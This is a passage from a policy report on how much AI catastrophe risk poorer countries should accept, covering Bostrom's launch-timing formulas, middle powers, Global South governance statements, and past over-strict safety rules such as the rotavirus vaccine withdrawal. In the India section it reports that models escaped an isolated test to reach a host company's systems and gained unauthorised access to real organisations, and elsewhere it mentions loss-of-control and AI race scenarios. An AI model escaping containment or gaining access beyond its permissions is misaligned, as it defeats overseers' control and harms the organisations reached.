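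Jones observes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to take such gambles. For example, with γ = 1 and δ = 2 per cent, v for the person on $4,200 starts at 3.75 and takes about twelve and a half years of growth to reach 5. This person should accept a total risk of about 22 per cent over those years, while an American should refuse the same technology outright.

A model fitted to American incomes supports the claim that poorer people should accept more risk, but its estimate of how much more is unreliable. At γ = 2, with b chosen to match American valuations, v falls to zero at about $5,700 a year. The formula therefore implies that anyone poorer than that would be better off dead, which is absurd.

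It also doesn't follow that rich societies should accept much risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if some risk of extinction remains. This result fails only if utility is unbounded, as at γ = 1. But Jones finds that if AI also lengthens lives, even a cautious person might accept a large risk, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

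### Bostrom's argument from longer lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds his case on this exception. He considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

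(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. More generally, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the annual risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

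These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the initial risk is p0 and it falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to wait is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 40 years left should then wait about nine years, even though 50 per cent is well below the 97 per cent threshold. Someone with 20 years left should wait only about four, because they are more likely to die before the launch.

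This is why Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should prefer earlier dates. He thinks the poor should too, because a successful launch would improve their lives more. A prioritarian, who gives a benefit more moral weight the worse off its recipient is, would therefore favour moving faster. Bostrom warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Governments could bungle a pause, for example, or make it permanent by accident.

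Poorer countries have younger populations, which might give their people more time to wait. Bostrom argues that the age difference narrows the gap in remaining years between rich and poor countries but does not close or reverse it. He cites two demographic studies but gives no figures for individual countries, and the claim is doubtful. For the world as a whole, he estimates remaining years by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth. For a hypothetical rich country with a life expectancy of 82 and a median age of 45, this method gives 37 years. For a hypothetical poor country with a life expectancy of 65 and a median age of 20, it gives 45. A proper test would need each country's life tables, but these examples show that a large enough age difference can reverse the gap. The estimate for the poor country is probably also too low, because life expectancy at birth includes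 infant deaths, and adults have already survived infancy.

A reversal would barely change whether to launch at all, since the break-even risk is about 97 per cent whether people have 37 or 45 years left. It would matter more for when to launch. People with more years left can wait longer, so the youth of people in poorer countries would partly offset the reason their poverty gives them to hurry.

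### Future generations, consent and averages

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. If someone also values humanity's future as much as 10,000 years of their own life, and expects that future to be equally good with or without superintelligence, their break-even risk falls from 97 per cent to about 12 per cent.

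Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves future generations to later work. Häggström calls that a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that readers may draw from the paper. Bostrom has replied to critics that he sees the interests of existing people as only one part of ethics, but a part worth working out separately. He adds that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live in the distant future, and not much to living people in other countries. If he is right about people in other countries, leading countries may set a cap without much regard for how much risk poorer countries would accept.

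Häggström also thinks Bostrom misjudges what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but he expects old people's concern for the young, who should prefer to wait, and young people's concern for the old to roughly cancel out. This leaves out concern for people not yet born.

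Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Since most people live in poorer countries, this would give people there considerable influence over the decision. A calculation that they have good reason to accept a risk does not give them any influence, and it does not entitle a company in California to impose the risk on them.

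Bostrom's use of averages is the biggest problem in working out who bears the cost. Suppose superintelligence gave 1,400 years of life to a tenth of humanity and changed nothing for the rest. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 176 years, and launching would raise the average as long as the risk was below 77 per cent. But nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit, so their own break-even risk would be zero. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but treats this as outside his paper's scope.

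### Adding the share of gains

His rule can be extended to cover unequal gains. Let V be the value of a country's future without a new model, G the potential gain from the model, and s the share of that gain the country expects to receive. If a catastrophe would destroy everything and has probability x, the country should accept the model when

(1 − x) × (V + sG) > V

and so when

x < sG ÷ (V + sG)

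Bostrom's rule is the case in which s = 1. The table applies the formula to invented values.

| Country | V | G | s | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, leads in AI | 100 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Rich, does not lead | 100 | 10 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Poorer, full share | 60 | 20 | 1 | 25% |
| Poorer, partial share | 60 | 20 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Poorer, small share | 60 | 20 | 0.1 | 3% |

A poorer country that expects a full share of the gains should accept almost three times as much risk as the rich leader, but only a third as much if it expects a tenth of the gains. The two countries should accept the same risk when the poorer one expects 30 per cent of the gains. The lower value of V does not mean that lives in poorer countries matter less, since each country's answer depends only on the size of the gain relative to what it already has.

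Several things could keep s low. Under the forecasts in an earlier section, poorer countries gain a smaller percentage of income from AI than rich ones, and gain it later. At the constant death rate Bostrom assumes, if people have 40 years left on average and the benefits arrive ten years late, about 22 per cent of those alive today will die before receiving any. Suppliers could also keep more of the gains. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* warns that the United States and China could withhold their best systems from countries that depend on them, or impose poor terms of trade.

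Greater exposure to harm further lowers the risk a country should accept. If a pandemic caused with AI's help would do twice as much proportional damage in a poorer country as in a rich one, the poorer country should accept only about half the probability it would accept if the damage were equal.

### Why middle powers might want a strict limit

Middle powers are states with significant economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) argue that these states face the dangers of superintelligence with little chance of sharing its benefits. (Their co-author Miotti drafted the 2023 treaty for a compute cap.) They expect the superpowers to race to build superintelligence unless there is an international agreement. In that race, one superpower may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, people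 may lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind may start a major war to stop its rival.

A middle power has little chance of winning this race and can do little to stop it. It could side with a superpower, a strategy that Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". This succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a ruinous war. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if its patron violated its sovereignty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this danger as a shift in international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".

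In the formula, such a country has a very small s. If it would lose more from subordination than it gained in wealth, sG would be negative, and it should oppose the model even with no risk of catastrophe. This argument is strongest for rich middle powers such as Japan, which need the gains less and might not share in them. A poorer country might not share in them either, but it has to weigh that doubt against its much greater need.

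The superpowers may have reason to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Losing control of superintelligence would harm both states, whichever built it. If that harm is large enough compared with the prize for winning, each state does better by pausing, whatever the other does. If the harm is somewhat smaller, both prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust the other to pause. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a pause easier to sustain.

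This model has only two countries, but its reasoning extends to a third. A country that cannot win would share the harm from losing control of AI and could gain only the benefits that spilled over from the winner. It should therefore want a pause at a lower level of danger than either competitor would, unless those benefits were large.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead advises middle powers to help the United States compete with China in return for guaranteed access to the best models, and to be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses. It also advises them to demand a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, though it thinks the United States might refuse.

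Access to AI could be worth a lot. A company that invents a widely useful technology often captures only a small part of its value, and competition between AI companies may keep prices down. Much of the rest could go to the owners of the factories, expertise and business relationships that AI needs to be useful, most of which are outside the United States. But Forethought also thinks the United States could end up producing as much as 99 per cent of the world's output. It therefore does not expect a good outcome without hard bargaining.

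Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and use AI in its own interests. The Oxford Martin School suggests that mid-sized economies could challenge the leaders by pooling resources. These proposals would raise a country's share of the gains, whereas a strict cap would lower its risk. The choice between them depends on how dangerous the next models are and how well a country can bargain. Forethought is thinking of places like Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which can bargain with chip-making equipment, data centres or military support. A poorer country without such leverage is less likely to raise its share, so a strict cap is relatively more attractive to it.

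### From superintelligence to lesser models

Bostrom's 97 per cent threshold is of little use for judging a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because it depends on a gain of 1,360 years of life. If existing models stay in service, as Scher and colleagues propose, the relevant gain is only what new models would add. The table shows how the break-even risk changes with the size of the gain for someone with 40 years left to live.

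| Potential gain from the new model | Break-even risk, full share | Break-even risk, one-tenth share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,360 years of life | 97% | 77% |
| 20 years | 33% | 5% |
| 1 year | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Even a small share of an enormous gain can justify a large risk. But if the gain is modest, cutting someone's share to a tenth cuts the risk worth accepting to little more than a tenth. Unequal sharing, which Bostrom leaves aside when discussing superintelligence, therefore matters more for a cap on less capable models.

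A temporary cap also takes away less than a permanent one. Let L be the part of a country's expected gain that it would lose by waiting. If the model will be safe by the end of the wait, the country should accept the risk of going ahead now only when

x < L ÷ (V + sG)

Suppose the gains to the poorer country in the earlier table would be spread evenly over 40 years and a cap would delay them by five years. With a full share, L is 2.5 and the break-even risk falls from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent. With a one-tenth share, it falls to about 0.4 per cent. Both figures would be higher if the cap lasted longer or removed only part of the danger.

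Bostrom would still object to the timing of such a cap. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing before full deployment, when researchers can study the finished system. A low compute cap would halt development much earlier, when he expects each year of waiting to improve safety less. His argument is a reason to doubt that five years under the cap would make the next models safe. The argument is weaker if states might not pause just before deployment, and Bostrom notes that competition makes it hard for one developer to pause alone.

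The risk is also smaller for less capable models. If the cap is too strict, the models it forbids carry no risk, and any country that would gain from them is worse off under the cap. But negotiators have to act on a probability. If they all put the risk at 1 per cent, the poorer country in the example should oppose the five-year cap if it expects a full share of the gains, and support it if it expects a tenth of that.

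## What do governments and publics outside the leading AI countries say they want?

Governments of developing countries ask for skills, money, computing power and a part in writing the rules. Their main joint statements in 2026 contain no request for a strict cap, although the formulas in the previous section imply that a poorer country should want one if it expects a small share of AI's gains. Campaign groups from the same countries want to ban particular uses of AI, whatever the size of the model.

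### Joint statements from 2026

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first United Nations (UN) Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Uruguay spoke there for China and the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates together at the UN, and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group wants lasting support for universities, regulators and research centres, paid for by voluntary funding, so that its members can develop AI as well as use it. It discusses safety in one paragraph near the end of the statement, which covers human oversight, transparency and bias, and adds that countries will need practical help to apply such principles. The statement does not mention frontier models, catastrophes or the pace of development.

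The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, identified four points on which views were converging. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), lists AI's promise for development, the gaps in infrastructure and skills, human rights (above all the protection of children), and the need to cooperate, but not the loss of control of AI.

In his opening speech, recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, UN secretary-general António Guterres complained of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". He asked for common baselines and testing methods for frontier systems, but did not ask developers to slow down. He said penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and hoped that AI could spread faster and become a "great equalizer".

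As of February, 87 countries, the European Union and a UN fund for farming had endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The United States and China endorsed it. Only twelve African countries did, and Nigeria and South Africa were not among them. The declaration covers cheaper access to AI, training for workers, scientific research and energy use. Its passage on security supports voluntary measures led by industry, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the full text.

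The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, declared in 2025 that every country, whatever its stage of development, has a right to benefit from AI, develop it and use it, as D'Auria reported for the BRICS Brasil website. BRICS ministers reaffirmed that statement in 2026, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. When the leaders met in New Delhi that September, they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, as Zhang (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. They also acknowledged its risks but did not agree on any restraint for frontier developers. An Indian newspaper columnist, MK (2026), criticised that omission in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should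 not*.

The African Union's executive council endorsed the union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which promotes AI for the continent's development and aims to make Africa a leader in building it responsibly. The African Union's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration* describes the communiqué of a later conference, whose participants promised to build computing capacity, data sets and skills, and to reduce AI's risks to society.

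### Would a cap conflict with these requests?

A government could pursue most of these aims under a strict cap. Those that would be harder to pursue include two from the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation, so that each country can set its own rules. It also asks that developing countries help set safety approaches and the accompanying tests. The table compares the main requests with a cap of 10^24 FLOP that leaves existing models in service.

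| Request | Who made it | Could a strict cap accommodate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, electricity and internet access | Group of 77, South Centre | Yes, and adapting existing models would require them |
| Open models that anyone can adapt | AI Impact Summit, South Centre | Yes for existing models, no for new ones above the cap |
| A part in setting safety rules | South Centre | Yes, if poorer countries help choose the level |
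| Room for national rules | Group of 77, South Centre | Only for models below the cap |
| A right to develop AI | BRICS leaders | Only for models below the cap |

A cap has to be uniform to work, because developers could otherwise move to a country with a looser limit. A government could therefore cite either of the last two requests against a cap. But neither the South Centre nor BRICS was discussing a cap, and a government could also cite the right to develop AI in favour of one. If all countries have an equal right to build AI, a cap that also binds the leading countries may respect that right better than a race only two countries can win. This argument is weaker if the leading countries keep the large models they have already trained.

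The Group of 77 says that AI governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shape it. By that standard, developing countries could reject a cap that only the United States and China had negotiated, even if its level suited everyone.

### Why the statements contain no limit

Timing explains part of the omission. Governments agreed on the New Delhi declaration in February and the Group of 77 spoke in early July, both before the open letter from AI company employees and Amodei's call for a slowdown. BRICS leaders adopted their declaration on 12 September, the same month as Amodei's call, but officials usually settle such texts well in advance. Still, Miotti's draft treaty had been public since 2023, so any government that wanted a cap already had a text to work from.

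The need for agreement probably matters more, because a government that privately wanted a limit would have had little chance of getting it into a joint text with either China or the United States. China joined the Group of 77's statement, and both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. In Geneva, the American delegate stressed adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In June, 34 countries had joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

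Developing countries are trying to raise their share of the gains (*s* in the previous section), but their statements don't show the caution that a small share should produce. Some governments may think a catastrophe is very unlikely, and others may not have examined the question.

These texts also do not support the prediction that richer middle powers would seek a strict limit. Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. They may have accepted its wording only as a compromise, so the endorsement is weak evidence of what they would do if someone proposed a treaty. Still, it means a negotiator could not assume they would support a strict limit.

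### India and the calls for a slowdown

Commentators disagree about what the calls for a slowdown mean for India. Analysts in *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, point out that India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI. They consider adopting AI more widely and managing the consequences a more immediate concern.

MK thinks India should ask for a pause, citing incidents that have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. MK is sceptical of predictions of extinction and would not base policy on one researcher's worst case, but thinks a government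 can want a limit without believing such predictions, because any country that depends on software already has an interest in AI safety.

MK proposes a temporary pause with a fixed date for review. Independent inspectors would work inside the companies, and certain abilities in a model, rather than the amount of compute used to train it, would trigger more testing or a halt. India would also have to secure wider access to AI, public computing power and systems in local languages. Without them, MK writes, a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". As of mid-September, according to MK, the Indian government had not publicly argued for slowing any technical progress.

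India could follow both pieces of advice for some time by spreading the use of existing models while supporting a cap on larger ones, as long as the cap left existing models in service. The two would conflict when an Indian developer wanted to train a model above the cap.

### China's two roles

China builds frontier models and also presents itself as a champion of countries that cannot. At the BRICS summit, President Xi Jinping promised that China would help set up an open-source AI community for the group, support work on large language models, and hold training courses, according to *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries had already signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and plans to base in Shanghai.

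China's interests differ from those of the countries it offers to help. A government that builds its services on Chinese models may come to rely on Chinese companies for the next version. The best models China could share would also require large training runs, so a low cap would limit what it could offer in future.

The supply of Chinese models could also shrink without a treaty. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese government was considering restrictions on its own models when Xi made his offer. A country that turned to China after Washington's export licence interrupted access to Anthropic's models in June could lose access again.

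Some governments maintain ties with both the United States and China. In June, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, at the group's meeting. In July, Kazakhstan's president attended China's AI conference in Shanghai, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Under a cap, a country like Kazakhstan would have reason to keep both the United States and China as suppliers, because the two would control most of the large models still in use.

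### What campaign groups want

Before the Geneva meeting, two coalitions of campaign groups from developing countries issued a joint statement. One has 45 member organisations and the other 26 (CADE, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*). They want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which means guarding against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. They also call for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously threatens human rights. Their examples include autonomous weapons, spyware, social scoring and tools that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). One of the two coalitions, the Global South Alliance, asked governments in a separate submission to define "AI red lines" around unacceptable applications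 and practices (*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

A compute cap would do little about most of these uses. Developers can train a face-recognition system with far less than 10^24 FLOP, and the danger comes from how police or governments use it. The moratorium would let a company train a model of any size. These groups and the supporters of a cap are mostly worried about different things, and calling for a moratorium does not mean the groups endorse a limit on training.

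The precautionary principle is closer to the case for a cap. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they recommend a low limit because nobody knows where danger begins. But the coalitions also want developing countries to build their own models, with access to a public computing facility, and a low cap would limit the size of those models. The coalitions would also apply the rule of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries accept heavier duties than poorer ones. A uniform cap would not satisfy that rule by itself.

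A UN consultation, which received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the Geneva meeting, found a similar division between governments and everyone else. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues and IT-Online. The ranking combines rich and poor countries, so it does not show separately what people in poorer countries want. "Safety" can also mean many things. In Geneva, Guterres devoted most of his remarks on safety to children, who may meet chatbots that pose as friends or encourage self-harm.

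### What the public wants

Organisations that write to the UN are not a representative sample of the public, so evidence of public opinion has to come from polls. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found that people in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America tend to be more nervous. This fits the argument that people with lower incomes have more to gain from AI, though income is only one of many differences between these regions.

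Excitement about AI is a poor predictor of whether people would support a cap. A mother in Lagos may want a chatbot to help her daughter with English and also want governments to ban models that could help someone start a pandemic. Under a treaty that left existing models in service, she could have both. Her excitement reflects how much she hopes to gain from AI, which corresponds to *G* in the previous section's formula, but we can infer little from it about *x*, the chance of disaster she would accept.

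To find out what people outside the leading AI countries want, a pollster would have to ask them about the trade-off directly. The question could be whether governments should forbid larger AI models until scientists show that the models are safe, even if new medicines took longer to arrive. The answers would probably depend on the wording. More people might favour a limit if the question mentioned extinction, and fewer if it mentioned a treatment for malaria.

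Pollsters also have trouble reaching the people whose consent matters most here. International surveys often take place online, but 2.2 billion people are offline. Those who answer an online poll in a poorer country are likely to be more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. They may be keener on AI because they already use it, or more anxious because they hold the office jobs it could replace, so it is hard to know which way the results are biased. Häggström demands the consent of a worldwide majority, which would require asking the people these polls miss.

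## Who paid when earlier safety rules were too strict?

Poor children almost certainly lost the most when the United States stopped using a vaccine against rotavirus in 1999. Two other cautious decisions, to delay a genetically modified rice in India and to stop spraying the insecticide DDT in South Africa, probably also hurt mainly poor people. But those losses are harder to measure, and it is less clear that caution in richer countries caused them.

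### The rotavirus vaccine

Nearly every child in the world catches rotavirus by the age of five. The diarrhoea it causes can kill a child by dehydration within days, but children who get fluids in time usually recover. In August 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, and about 600,000 American infants received it over the next nine months. Then doctors began to report cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Almost all children recover with prompt treatment, but some need surgery. One vaccinated child died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine*.

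The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, investigated, and its *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the risk at one or two extra bowel obstructions for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. In October 1999 the manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine, and the agency's advisory committee voted to stop recommending it. The committee considered the condition serious and believed that American doctors could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving fluids. The second reason did not apply to children who lived a day's journey from the nearest clinic.

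*Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar, Hummelman and colleagues, 2003) estimated that rotavirus killed 440,000 children a year, 82 per cent of them in low-income countries. A child in a low-income country had a 1 in 205 chance of dying of it by age five, compared with 1 in 48,680 in a high-income country. The table applies these risks to 10,000 infants, assuming that the vaccine would have prevented half of the deaths.

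| Per 10,000 infants | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths by age five without a vaccine | 0.2 | 49 |
| Deaths the vaccine would prevent | 0.1 | 24 |
| Bowel obstructions the vaccine would cause | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

In a rich country, RotaShield would have caused ten or twenty obstructions for each death it prevented, but in a poor one it would have prevented at least twelve deaths for each obstruction. In poor countries it would therefore have saved far more children than it killed, even if no child with an obstruction had reached a surgeon.

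The decision was cautious even if only American children are counted. About 137 in every 10,000 went to hospital with rotavirus before the age of five. If the vaccine had prevented half of those stays, it would have kept nearly 70 children out of hospital for every one or two it put there. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012) draws on committee transcripts and interviews with former CDC officials and advisers. It finds that officials also wanted to protect public confidence in vaccination, which several unrelated scares were already straining. That was a reasonable worry, since parents who lost trust over RotaShield might have refused the measles vaccine too.

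### Why poorer countries did not use it

In February 2000 the WHO held a meeting on rotavirus vaccines for developing countries, and some of their health ministers were reluctant to use RotaShield. *New Hope for Defeating Rotavirus* (Glass 2006) quotes a senior Indian official: "I know this vaccine would save 100,000 children in my country." But the official did not expect to be forgiven after the first bowel obstruction if India had allowed a vaccine that the United States had withdrawn. Nobody could identify the children the vaccine had saved, although parents would know if it had harmed their child. The Los Angeles Times reports that health officials in Africa and Asia also feared that people would see their countries as a dumping ground for a product rich countries had rejected.

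The ministers also had scientific reasons to hesitate. Wyeth had run most of its trials in the United States and Finland, and vaccines of this type often work less well in poor countries, perhaps because of malnutrition. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005), the ministers therefore had no reliable evidence for their own populations. RotaShield also cost $38 a dose, and each child needed three doses.

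Glass, who studied rotavirus at the CDC and campaigned for a vaccine, thought that giving it only to very young babies might cut the risk of obstruction to 1 in 30,000. In 2005 a WHO safety committee concluded that too few infants had received the vaccine before 60 days of age to tell, according to WHO's *Safety of rotavirus vaccines* (2009). The committee also expected many countries to have great difficulty keeping to such an early schedule.

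Researchers eventually tested RotaShield in a poor rural area, in a trial of 998 newborns in northern Ghana. Two early doses prevented about 61 per cent of rotavirus illness (*Efficacy, immunogenicity, and safety of two doses of a tetravalent rotavirus vaccine*, 2013). The trial was far too small to measure a side effect that affects one infant in 10,000, but it shows that the vaccine could have done much of what its supporters hoped.

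### How many lives did the delay cost?

The children who most needed a replacement vaccine got it last. Mexico approved a new vaccine, Rotarix, in July 2004, and the United States licensed another, RotaTeq, in 2006. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) explains that the WHO waited for trials in Africa and Asia, where the new vaccines were 50 to 64 per cent effective, before recommending vaccination for all children in 2009. India began routine vaccination in March 2016 and took until April 2020 to cover the whole country, according to *Universal immunization program in India*. After RotaShield's withdrawal, American infants waited about seven years for a replacement, and Indian infants waited more than sixteen for a public programme. The withdrawal does not explain all of India's delay, because the government also spent years helping a domestic company develop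 a vaccine it could sell cheaply.

*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* accepts that the withdrawal was prudent in the United States, but argues that the failure to test and use RotaShield in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths over the following decade. That estimate is probably too high. At the rate Parashar and colleagues estimate, rotavirus killed about 4.4 million children in ten years. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths and reached every child from the first day would have saved 2.2 million. If it had reached a quarter of children on average, it would still have saved about 550,000.

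The wait did bring safer vaccines. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, which models 135 low- and middle-income countries, estimates that current vaccines cause one extra obstruction for every 46,000 fully vaccinated children and prevent 369 deaths for each death they cause. RotaShield's risk of obstruction was about five times as high. If it had been equally effective and its obstructions equally deadly, it would have prevented roughly 75 deaths for each one it caused.

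### Golden Rice and European caution

Golden Rice has two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, more than half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. The rice's developers built a prototype in 1999 and expected to have commercial varieties by 2002, but more than a decade later neither India nor Bangladesh had approved it.

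Supporters of strict regulation argue that genetic engineering changes a plant in unpredictable ways. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that conventional breeding does too, and that extensive reviews have found no harm to human health from genetically modified crops. Greenpeace, the environmental campaign group, has argued that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of the rice a day to get enough vitamin A, and that there are cheaper ways to provide it. The 3-kilogram figure applies only to a child who gets no vitamin A from anything else. Pills and fortified food have been available for years, but they have not ended vitamin A deficiency.

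Wesseler and Zilberman estimate that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay. Waiting has some value because a government may learn whether its fears are justified, whereas it may be unable to undo the damage from a crop it has already approved. But the health benefits lost while waiting can't be recovered. Wesseler and Zilberman calculate that waiting was the better choice only if the feared costs were at least $199 million a year. They infer these costs from India's inaction, since nobody observed them, and include political costs, such as lost votes, as well as possible harm from the crop.

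The estimate of lives lost depends on whether Golden Rice was ready in 2002. The first version contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, while the best later versions contained up to 35, so children who ate it in the early years would have gained much less. Critics also argue that breeders had trouble producing a variety that grew as well as the rice farmers already planted, a problem no regulator could have fixed. *Golden Rice* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2016), a reply to such concerns, maintains that misguided regulation has led to the loss of millions of healthy life years. The Philippines allowed commercial planting in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024, before anyone could measure a national effect on children's health.

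Europeans could refuse genetically modified crops with little harm to themselves, because they have plenty of food and rarely lack vitamin A. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. This also affected farmers elsewhere. Grain from different fields mixes easily, so a country that planted such crops could lose European customers. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American maize that might have been genetically modified, citing health risks and the danger to its exports to Europe. Aid agencies found other food for Zambia, so the episode is better evidence of how far European caution reached than of how many people it harmed.

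Fear of losing exports explains less about Golden Rice, because its developers meant it for poor families in the countries that grew it. India also approved genetically modified cotton in 2002, so it was not simply following Europe. Wesseler and Zilberman give more weight to campaign groups, citing political science research on the groups' strong influence on decisions in developing countries. But Indians had their own reasons to object to the crops, and Indian officials made the decision.

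### DDT in South Africa

DDT is a cheap insecticide that lasts for years in the environment and builds up in animals' bodies. Many rich countries banned it in the 1970s, after heavy use on farms harmed birds. Malaria programmes use much less than farmers did and spray it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. South Africa used this method to eliminate its most dangerous malaria mosquito, *Anopheles funestus*, in the 1950s, according to *Pyrethroid resistance in southern African Anopheles funestus extends to Likoma Island*.

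In 1996 two South African provinces, KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga, stopped using DDT in houses. *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* attributes the change to local people's dislike of the chemical. The provinces switched to a pyrethroid, another type of insecticide, which had been equally effective in tests at the time, so they had no reason to expect less protection.

Pyrethroid-resistant *Anopheles funestus* then returned. *Indoor collections of the Anopheles funestus group* reports that by 1999–2000, malaria cases in the worst-affected part of KwaZulu-Natal had risen to seven times their 1994 level. In March 2000, the province brought back DDT for traditional houses and kept using pyrethroids for others.

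The rise in malaria had other causes besides the switch from DDT. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* gives equal prominence to the malaria parasite's growing resistance to the standard drug, which would have made the disease harder to cure whichever insecticide was sprayed. In Mpumalanga, annual cases rose from 1,206 in 1987 to 11,171 in 1999 and 13,856 in 2000, when floods contributed (*Changes in malaria morbidity and mortality in Mpumalanga Province, South Africa*). Because these figures start nine years before the switch, some of the increase may have preceded it. The recovery also had several causes, including a new drug in KwaZulu-Natal and the start of spraying across the border in southern Mozambique. It is therefore hard to say how many people fell ill because the provinces had stopped using DDT.

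Foreign caution is also hard to blame, because South African provinces made the decision and their own residents bore the consequences. Neighbouring Mozambique's choice of insecticide may have mattered more. The country had replaced DDT with a pyrethroid in 1993, and Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues (2007) found in *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control* that resistance appeared quickly there too. The resistant mosquitoes in KwaZulu-Natal turned up just south of the Mozambican border. Mozambique returned to DDT in 2005.

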